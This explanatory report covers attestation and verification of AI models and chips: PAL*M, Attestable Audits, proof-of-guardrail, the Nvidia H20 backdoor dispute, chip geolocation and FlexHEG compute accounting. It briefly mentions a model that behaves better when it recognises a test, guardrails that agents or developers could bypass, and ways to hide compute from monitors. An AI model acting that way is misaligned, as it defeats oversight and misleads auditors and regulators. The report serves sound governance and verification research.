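To go beyond a model's identity, someone has to record what happened to it. *Property attestation* is a signed statement of how an operation's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a certain score came from running a certain test on a certain model. An earlier system, Laminator, produced such statements for small classifiers inside Intel's SGX. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the idea to large generative models in January 2026. Their prototype uses a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. It works in six steps:

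1. The operator starts a virtual machine containing PAL\*M, and Intel's TDX module measures its software.
2. Someone requests an operation, such as an evaluation, and supplies a challenge based on the current time to prevent replay.
3. The virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them.
4. It runs the operation on the processor and the GPU, and obtains the GPU's attestation.
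5. It hashes the outputs and puts the name of the operation, the challenge and the hashes into its TDX report, which Intel's quoting enclave signs.
6. A regulator or customer checks the signature and the evidence for both chips, then compares the hashes with reference values from an authority they trust.

The main operations are as follows.

| Operation | Main inputs that PAL\*M hashes | Outputs that PAL\*M hashes |
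|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Dataset | Processed dataset |
| Attribute distribution | Dataset | Statistics, such as word frequencies |
| Training | Dataset, settings, model architecture | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning or quantization | Original model, settings, any new data | Changed model |
| Evaluation | Model, test data | Score |
| Single answer | Model, question | Answer |
| Chat session | Model, question | Answer and conversation history |

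These records can form a chain because the output of one operation can be the input of the next. If the output model hash in a fine-tuning record matches the input model hash in an evaluation record, a regulator knows that the score belongs to the fine-tuned model. The records contain hashes, so the data and weights can stay secret.

People still have to establish what each hash refers to. For example, PAL\*M can attest that a model came from a dataset with a particular hash, but an authority has to confirm that the hash belongs to a licensed collection of medical articles.

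### Hashing data that doesn't fit in memory

A training dataset can exceed 800 gigabytes, so software often leaves it on disk and reads records in random order as needed. The operator controls the disk and could swap a record after an initial hash but before the model trains on it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when reading it. It can't combine the hashes the way measured boot does, because that method gives a different value for each order.

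PAL\*M instead uses a *multiset hash*, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a prime with more than 600 digits. In a toy version with the prime 101, three records with the hashes 12, 7 and 30 have a product of 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96. The order of the records doesn't affect the remainder, but if the operator replaces the third record with one whose hash is 31, the remainder changes to 79.

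The order of records can still affect what a model learns, and an operator might try to exploit this by supplying record 9 when the virtual machine asks for record 5. PAL\*M joins each record to the requested position before hashing, so such a swap changes the result. The method works only when an operation reads every record exactly once.

### What the measurements cost

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation, so the relative slowdown is greater for operations that need less computation per record. The table compares running times with and without PAL\*M for datasets read from disk. Both runs used TDX, so the comparison excludes any slowdown from TDX itself.

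| Operation | Model | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution | None | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training | GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session, 50 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
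| Single answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total running time, which gives a lower figure than a share of the original time, but the evaluation and the chat session still slightly exceed 11%. The overhead is high for a single answer because hashing the 15-gigabyte model took 27 seconds. The chat session spread that time over 50 prompts.

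The team used Tamarin, a program for analysing protocols, to verify that an operator can't forge or alter the records, under assumptions that exclude physical attacks and side channels. Someone with a key stolen through TEE.fail could therefore sign a record of training that never took place. The training test used a very small model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, on one GPU. Companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs, and the team leaves proofs of distributed training to future work.

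### An audit that a customer can check later

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that never recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. An auditor has written 500 test questions and wants to keep them secret from the developer, who doesn't want the auditor to copy the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this situation.

The developer and the auditor each check a fresh TEE's attestation and encrypt their files with its public key. The TEE hashes the model and the test, giving, say, 7c1e and b204. It runs the test in an isolated area, so neither the auditor's code nor the developer's can interfere with the measurements. The model answers all 500 questions safely. The TEE signs a record that links 7c1e, b204 and the score of 500, and publishes it in a transparency log.

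Months later, another TEE loads the model to serve the hospital. It hashes the weights and stops if the result is not 7c1e. If the hash matches, the hospital sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Their published figure of 21.7 times compares the cost on an ordinary processor with the cost on a GPU, and using the enclave roughly doubles the processor cost. PAL\*M's results suggest that an audit on a confidential GPU would now cost far less.

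### Where the claim can still fail

The hospital now has good evidence that the model scored 500 out of 500 on test b204. The claim that its chatbot is safe can still be false for several reasons, even if every signature is valid.

| Weak point | How the claim fails |
|---|---|
| The test | The questions cover adults, but the hospital treats children |
| The choice of record | The developer tests 20 versions and publishes only the one that passes |
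| The model | It recognises a test and behaves better than usual |
| The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | The operator adds "always give an exact dose", and the weights still hash to 7c1e |
| A tool outside the TEE | The model looks up a dose in a database that returns the wrong figure |
| The running system | An attacker alters the weights in memory after the TEE has hashed them |

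A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare errors. If the model gave a dangerous answer to 0.6% of questions, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.994⁵⁰⁰) of passing all 500. At that rate, a million real questions would produce about 6,000 dangerous answers. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble what doctors and patients ask.

Attestation can address some of these weak points, though it cannot establish whether a test measures the right things. The TEE could hash the system prompt along with the weights, and the auditor could run the test with the same prompt. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue challenges that expire, to discourage a developer from repeating an operation until the result looks good.

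Quantization also creates a gap between the model that is audited and the model that is served. The Nitro prototype lacked the memory for the full Llama-3.1-8B model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the full model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Their protocol allows a developer to have the 4-bit version audited and then serve the full model, with an attestation that the 4-bit version was derived from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

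Some services also keep several models on one machine and use a router to choose between them. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites attacks that manipulate the router's choice without changing any model or code. As a remedy, it discusses *proof of execution*, which requires the hardware to show that the attested operation ran and that only its latest run influenced the output.

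### A guardrail that ran but may not have worked

Many developers add a *guardrail*, a separate program that screens what an AI agent receives and does. A user of someone else's agent can't tell whether its guardrail is switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a way to prove that it is.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which the TEE measures at startup. The developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper, where everything the agent receives or sends must pass through the guardrail. For each reply, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The report shows the user that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent's instructions.

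Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. Their checks caught every simulated attack, including changes to the guardrail's code, the attestation and the reply. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each attestation added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost about 18.5 times as much, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave needs a machine with more memory.

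This overhead seems acceptable for a business, but the guardrails themselves made many errors. In the test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The unsafe messages it missed would get through with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A fact-checking guardrail called Loki caught 81% of false answers.

The guardrail has to be open source for users to recognise its measurement, so a dishonest developer can study it and search for wording that it lets through. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text instructions, and they warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

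The prototype also depends on services outside the TEE. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the replies, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper requested a safety verdict, but not which model produced it, so a provider could substitute a weaker model for Llama Guard without invalidating the proof. Users also have to trust Amazon, which both runs the Nitro servers and signs the attestations.

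### From raw data to the model in use

The audit and the guardrail concern a finished model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) examines the whole process and reports that nobody had made all of it verifiable. It concentrates on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs or requiring trust in a chip.

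| Stage | What existed in 2025 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Cameras that sign their images | Similar signatures for many other kinds of data |
| Selection and processing | Proofs for a few basic operations | Proof that the training data came from the raw data as claimed |
| Training | Proofs for fairly small models | A link to the model that users receive |
| Evaluation | Proofs of benchmark scores | A way to keep the model's architecture secret |
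| Answering users | Proofs for models up to about the size of GPT-2 | In most systems, a link to the proof of training |
| Removing data from a model | Proofs that a model no longer uses a record | Any check that the service has switched to the new model |

Selection and processing had the least support. A developer may filter billions of web pages, remove copyrighted or violent material and convert the rest into numbers, but Balan and colleagues found only isolated methods for proving parts of this work. They found no method for checking whether a service has switched models after removing data.

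PAL\*M narrows several of these gaps by using trusted hardware instead of mathematical proofs, which remain very slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, a fairly small image model. PAL\*M can attest that a particular program turned one dataset into another, and its hashes link training to later answers. The same hashes could show that a service has switched to a new model, although PAL\*M doesn't yet attest that a model has forgotten anything. It also can't show where the first dataset came from, or that the developer declared all of its data.

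Two systems from September 2026 address parts of the training stage. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that lets outsiders check what data went into a model without learning how the developer trained it. The method can reveal that a developer used undeclared data while keeping the data private. The paper tests it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. States that agree to limit AI training might want similar evidence, though for far larger models.

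The other system, in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), is for GPUs without a confidential mode. It certifies *differentially private* training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. A TEE in the main processor generates the noise and updates the model, while the GPU does the heavy calculations. The TEE then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work to catch errors or cheating.

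## The Nvidia H20 dispute: checking a chip made by someone else

A signed record of how a model was trained or tested is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Buyers usually have to trust the maker's account of what is inside the chip. In July 2025, the Chinese government publicly declined to trust Nvidia's account of the H20.

Nvidia made the H20, a Hopper GPU less powerful than the H100, to sell in China under US export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted explanations and documents about "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's protections, and a kill switch is a way to disable the system remotely.

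The regulator gave two reasons, which TRT World quotes. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that US experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The notice contained no technical evidence. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Outsiders could check the denial no better than the accusation, because Nvidia did not release the firmware or design files.

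The claim about tracking has some basis. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have built a simple location check for the H100, which is closely related to the H20. But that check needs software that communicates with outside servers, and nobody has shown that H20s shipped with that software running. No public evidence supports the claim about remote shutdown.

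A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator appears not to have published any finding since. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20. In January 2026, according to Reuters, as cited by the Washington Examiner, China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Hopper chip. It seems unlikely that China would have done so if its engineers had found a working kill switch in the H20. By December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

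### Measuring distance by delay

The American proposals behind the first complaint target smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a shell company in Malaysia or another third country typically buys restricted chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. US officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip went after the sale.

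GPS would be precise but is a poor way to locate chips. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. The institute prefers to measure communication delay, which locates a chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres but is harder to fake.

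A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with its hardware key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. The signal had to travel both ways, and nothing travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 180 in optical fibre, according to IVPN, a company that sells virtual private networks. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is just across the strait in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

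| Reply time | Maximum distance at the vacuum speed | Maximum distance in fibre | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 900 km | 540 km | No |
| 14 ms | 2,100 km | 1,260 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 3,600 km | Yes |

A reply after 40 milliseconds doesn't show that the chip is in China. The signal may have taken an indirect route or waited in a congested network, or the chip may have been slow to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the farthest the chip could be if the signal travelled at the speed of light. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. It therefore works best if the owner has to show that the chip is where it should be, and officials investigate when the owner can't.

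*Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* (2024) applied the same physical limit to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of internet measurement devices, and found 197 devices (1.5%) that were probably not where their operators had reported. About half of these responded from at least 1,000 miles away.

With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using past delays to estimate the most likely position. This estimate is more precise but easier to fool. Someone who leases dark fibre, a private cable with no other traffic on it, can send replies faster than the public internet usually does, which makes a distant chip seem closer. Dark fibre can't defeat the strict bound, because its signals still travel slower than light in a vacuum.

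The check also fails if someone copies the chip's key, as researchers have done with AMD and Intel server processors. A computer in Johor could then answer the landmark while the chip worked in Shenzhen. A smuggler who controlled a landmark could falsify the measurements. The chip can respond only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the check cannot track it during shipping or storage.

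Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These are small sums for Nvidia. Physical inspections cost more per visit and are not foolproof. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends delay checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. It says the combination should produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention.

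### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require security mechanisms in high-performance AI chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It doesn't require delay checks. The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) would also accept facility inspections or company "attestations", which here seem to be declarations rather than signed measurements.

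In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill in the House of Representatives, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been more positive in private, saying "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

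Nvidia's own products support Foster's version. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence was already monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had denied that there was any evidence of this.

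The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law but has not passed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The same package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

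### Why the check alarms a buyer

Supporters of the act reject the comparison with a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that a location check reveals a chip's approximate region but not the models or data on it. IAPS argues that the method lets owners make verifiable claims and doesn't let anyone monitor them unilaterally. They are right about the technology, since a chip can respond to a landmark server without having a shutdown function.

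A Chinese buyer still has reasons to worry. The chip would need to connect to servers run by an American company or its contractor. The function would probably arrive in firmware that Nvidia signs and the buyer can't read, and a later update could add something else. American researchers have also written openly about what might be added. IAPS discusses disabling chips whose location nobody can verify, or limiting their capabilities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that a chip could restrict itself in a country under export controls. China would be the obvious target of these proposals, though they don't show that an H20 can do such things.

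Washington wants a check that a Chinese owner can't fake or refuse without attracting attention. For Beijing, this means that hardware in Chinese data centres would report reliably to a rival. Letting owners switch the check off would remove much of the threat to China, but smugglers would switch it off too. Nvidia also worries that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips may buy from Huawei.

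### What a buyer can inspect

A buyer with physical access to an H20 can check a fair amount. Engineers can record what the server sends and block connections they don't recognise. A kill switch that needs an outside message won't work on a machine that receives none, though one that runs on a timer would. The buyer can read Nvidia's open drivers and the published code of Fleet Intelligence. The GPU's attestation doesn't help a buyer who suspects Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies the reference values.

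Testing can't rule out a hidden function. Suppose a chip stops working when it receives one particular 64-bit number. An engineer trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to go through them all. The circuit that recognises the number could also be tiny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed security block that would check licences on the chip and need fewer than 40,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

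### Hardware trojans

A malicious change to a chip's circuits is called a *hardware trojan*. It usually has a trigger, which waits for some rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, for example by leaking a key. The chip's designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or the factory could add one.

Photographing a chip and comparing the images with its design can reveal changes made at the factory. Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues, mostly from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, tested this in their 2023 study *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four chips that Moos had designed, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. A smaller number broadly means smaller features.

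The team couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos made 40 small changes to the design files instead. The others didn't know where the changes were. They ground the chips down, took thousands of electron-microscope images and used software to compare each standard cell (a small circuit that performs a simple logical operation) with the design.

They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. A person can recheck 500 images, so the result is encouraging for a company that wants to check a factory's work.

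Comparing the chip with its design files would not have settled the H20 dispute. Nvidia keeps those files secret. Even if it handed them over, a backdoor added by its own designers would be in both the files and the chip, so the comparison would show no difference. To find it, Chinese engineers would have to work out what the circuits do, which is a much larger job than checking that they match the design.

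Some trojans don't alter the visible layout. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Georg Becker and colleagues, showed that a factory could weaken a random number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. Ordinary images of the wiring would not reveal the change.

The H20's manufacturing process is several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and the chip is far bigger than the ones in the Bochum study. At the study's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion standard cells would produce more than 300,000 images to check by hand.

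Newer methods can at least see features that small. In 2024 Tomas Aidukas, Nicholas Phillips and colleagues, led from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, used X-rays to image a piece of a commercial 7-nanometre chip. Their *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, enough to make out individual transistors, and a speed of about 14,000 resolution elements (roughly, 3D pixels) per second. At that speed, a slice one millimetre square and a thousandth of a millimetre thick would take about 35 years to image, and the H100 covers about 800 square millimetres. An inspector could use the method on a few suspicious spots, but not on a whole AI chip.

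### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders look for a backdoor in the design itself, a problem that image comparison doesn't solve. OpenTitan publishes the plans for a complete root-of-trust chip, including its circuit descriptions, start-up code and tests. Google, whose Titan chips use OpenTitan, launched the project in 2019 with the non-profit company lowRISC, which manages it.

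Caliptra is a smaller design that a chip maker builds into a larger processor or GPU. It holds the chip's identity, measures its firmware and signs its attestations. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022, and its circuit description and firmware are public too. A buyer could therefore study this part of the chip directly, whereas AMD's security processor is undocumented and has to be reverse engineered. The rest of the GPU would remain closed and could still contain a kill switch. The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came out before Caliptra, so Caliptra doesn't help anyone check an H20.

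Neither project can show that a particular chip matches the published design. The public files describe what the circuits should do. A manufacturer uses commercial software to turn that description into a physical layout, adds proprietary parts such as memory and sensors, and sends the result to a factory. Someone could insert a trojan at any of these stages. Hardware has no equivalent of a reproducible build, because a buyer can't calculate a hash of a chip. Two manufacturers starting from the same OpenTitan files will also produce different layouts.

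To check the chip, a buyer would need the final layout, which usually contains the factory's trade secrets, and would then have to take samples apart as the Bochum team did. This destroys the samples, so the buyer can only infer that the remaining chips are the same. An attacker who tampered with one chip in a thousand would probably escape detection, because a sample of 20 chips from such a batch has about a 2% chance of including an altered one. Rival states that use chips to enforce rules they have agreed on would have to solve the same problem.

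### Huawei's Ascend chips

A Chinese buyer can avoid Nvidia by buying from Huawei, which sells Ascend AI chips, its own main processors and the software that connects them to AI programs. The buyer can then run a Chinese model on an almost entirely Chinese stack. It no longer has to trust Nvidia or worry about a secret order from Washington, but it depends on Huawei instead.

Huawei documents some of the same protections as its American competitors, including secure boot in its product manuals. *Ascend-CC*, a 2024 paper by Aritra Dhar and colleagues at Huawei, presents a confidential mode for Ascend chips. The mode keeps the data and the model encrypted outside the chip, treats the host computer as untrusted, and attests to the task that the chip runs. The researchers tested it with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and report little slowdown. This is a research design, so it doesn't show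 that the Ascend chips on sale offer such a mode. Even if they did, Huawei would be vouching for its own chips, as Nvidia does.

A domestically designed chip may also be made in a foreign factory. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. A buyer worried about changes at the factory would have the same concern about those Huawei chips as about Nvidia's.

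The Chinese government can verify a domestic supplier's chips more easily than a foreign one's. It can order Huawei to hand over design files, send inspectors into Chinese factories and prosecute employees who lie, none of which it can do to Nvidia in California. Someone still has to do the verification, though, and these powers wouldn't prevent an honest mistake like the one that exposed the root seeds in AMD's Milan chips. An ordinary Chinese company has no such powers over Huawei, and a Malaysian data centre that buys Huawei's Ascend chips is in much the same position as Beijing was with the H20.

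## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: chips that rival states could both trust

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. Each government would have to rely on chips in the other's data centres. Inspectors could count those chips but couldn't see what they were calculating, and neither side would let the other read its models and data to find out.

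*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposed a device for this situation. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, is a small, open computer sealed in a box with an AI chip. The computer monitors the chip's work and signs statements about it. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal.

The small computer, called the *guarantee processor*, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It could read all data and instructions passing in either direction, and encrypt whatever leaves. It could certify, for instance, that a certain model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without disclosing the exact number or anything about the model. Guarantee processors on different chips would also exchange signed messages, since a large training run uses thousands of chips and one chip's work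 reveals little about the whole run.

The sealed box protects both the chip and the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes walls that contain a fine mesh of conductors, so that drilling through a wall changes an electrical measurement. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the server. A *tamper-evident* box only has to show inspectors later that someone opened it. If the device must also enforce a rule, the box has to be *tamper-responsive*, meaning it acts before an intruder can disable the guarantee processor. It could erase the secret keys and then destroy the chip with a burst of stored electricity or by igniting a thin layer of nanothermite.

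The guarantees are flexible because their rules can be changed. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them, for example four of five governments. The signer could also be a single company or just the chip's owner. Governments could limit the device to reporting, or let it block forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip that enforces rules should stop working unless its owner installs an update about every three months. Otherwise the owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it.

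### Counting the operations in a training run

*Compute accounting* means adding up the arithmetic that went into a model. The basic estimate is:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 16-bit number format often used for training. If 10,000 of them run at 40% utilization for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a third of the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. It is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties.

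Repeating this multiplication proves little, because the developer supplied the figures. Suppose the site has 50,000 chips, and the developer says the other 40,000 only answer customers' questions.

| What really happens | Chips used for training | Time | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared run | 10,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| The whole site trains one model | 50,000 | 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
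| Five declared runs, each continuing from the last | 10,000 | 450 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

Petrie and Aarne would catch both kinds of cheating by tracking data as it moves between chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a list with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. When one chip sends data to another, the list goes with it. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own list and, where both lists include the same chip, keeps the higher of the two figures.

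Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. The list would instead show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly totals 3,000. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally send one another.

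If the whole site trains one model, all 50,000 chips therefore appear on the list. Five successive runs are harder to catch, because the developer could save a half-trained model, restart the chips to clear their lists, and load the model as if it were ordinary training data. To slow this down, the design requires either that an auditor confirm where outside data came from or that the developer wait before using it. This doesn't prevent cheating, but Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to accumulate 10²⁷ operations.

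The method's weakest point may be its assumption that each guarantee processor can measure how much work its own chip has done. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia built them for debugging and that firmware can access them. Another option is to estimate the work from the chip's power use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how well this would work against a determined cheat, using measurements from Nvidia's older A100. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast as declared work in a 16-bit one.

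That worst case may not be achievable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If the same share applied to the 50,000-chip site, the developer could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to break the limit.

Even an exact count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Training methods improve, so developers can build more capable models each year without exceeding a fixed limit. The guarantee processor also can't detect why someone runs a calculation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

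### What exists and how long the rest would take

Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures power, but a complete FlexHEG would need much more. The table summarises their assessment of its parts.

| Part | Available in some form in 2025 | Possible to add to existing machines | Needs research or new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Security processors and programmable network cards | A card in a spare slot, or a replacement network card | An open processor inside the AI chip |
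| Sealed box | Boxes for small cryptographic devices | Seals, cameras and tamper-evident racks | A box that resists a state and lets out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip |
| Checks on the work | Signed records from TEEs | Records that auditors read by hand | Automatic checks that keep the details secret |

They think the network card is the most promising place for a retrofit, because data going to other servers has to pass through it. The box is a harder problem. They found only four products with the highest US security rating for such enclosures, all for cryptographic devices, and they think a state could probably defeat even the best. They estimate that a serious research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. They roughly guess that AI companies would tolerate paying 1 to 2% more for hardware, or up to 20% more with strong political support.

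If the parts fit existing hardware easily, Petrie and Aarne think engineers could deploy a retrofit within two to four years. For features inside the chip, they expect 3.7 to 7.9 years before the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI. Ansari's figures for on-chip counting total 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. These similar estimates are not fully independent, because Ansari took the figures from earlier work led by Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the FlexHEG reports.

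Ansari places FlexHEG in the third of four categories, "requires R&D", on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari also notes that nobody has worked out how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would slow it down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Petrie and nine other researchers, lists tampering, privacy, cost and lead time among the unsolved problems. It recommends starting the research before governments know whether they want such devices, because hardware takes so long to change.

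Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that AI companies are now building. The shortest estimate was 3.7 years, so even if chip makers had started work in April 2025, they would not have finished until the end of 2028. Only a retrofit could have met the 2027 target.

### When the owner is the suspect

Existing TEEs already sign records of the software they run, but those records wouldn't be enough to verify a treaty because TEEs aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. In a treaty, the suspected cheat owns the machine, keeps it in a guarded building for years, and may be a government with its own chip laboratories. Such an owner could easily repeat an attack like TEE.fail, then use the chips for a large training run and sign a record of a small one. China would also have to trust American chip makers' assurances, which it declined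 to do in the H20 dispute.

Even an intact TEE can attest only to programs that run inside it, and the owner can run others elsewhere. This matters little to a chatbot user, whose phone sends nothing to a server that can't produce an attestation. But a treaty inspector needs to know about the work that has no attestation. FlexHEG is meant to close this gap by putting the guarantee processor on the chip's only route to the outside.

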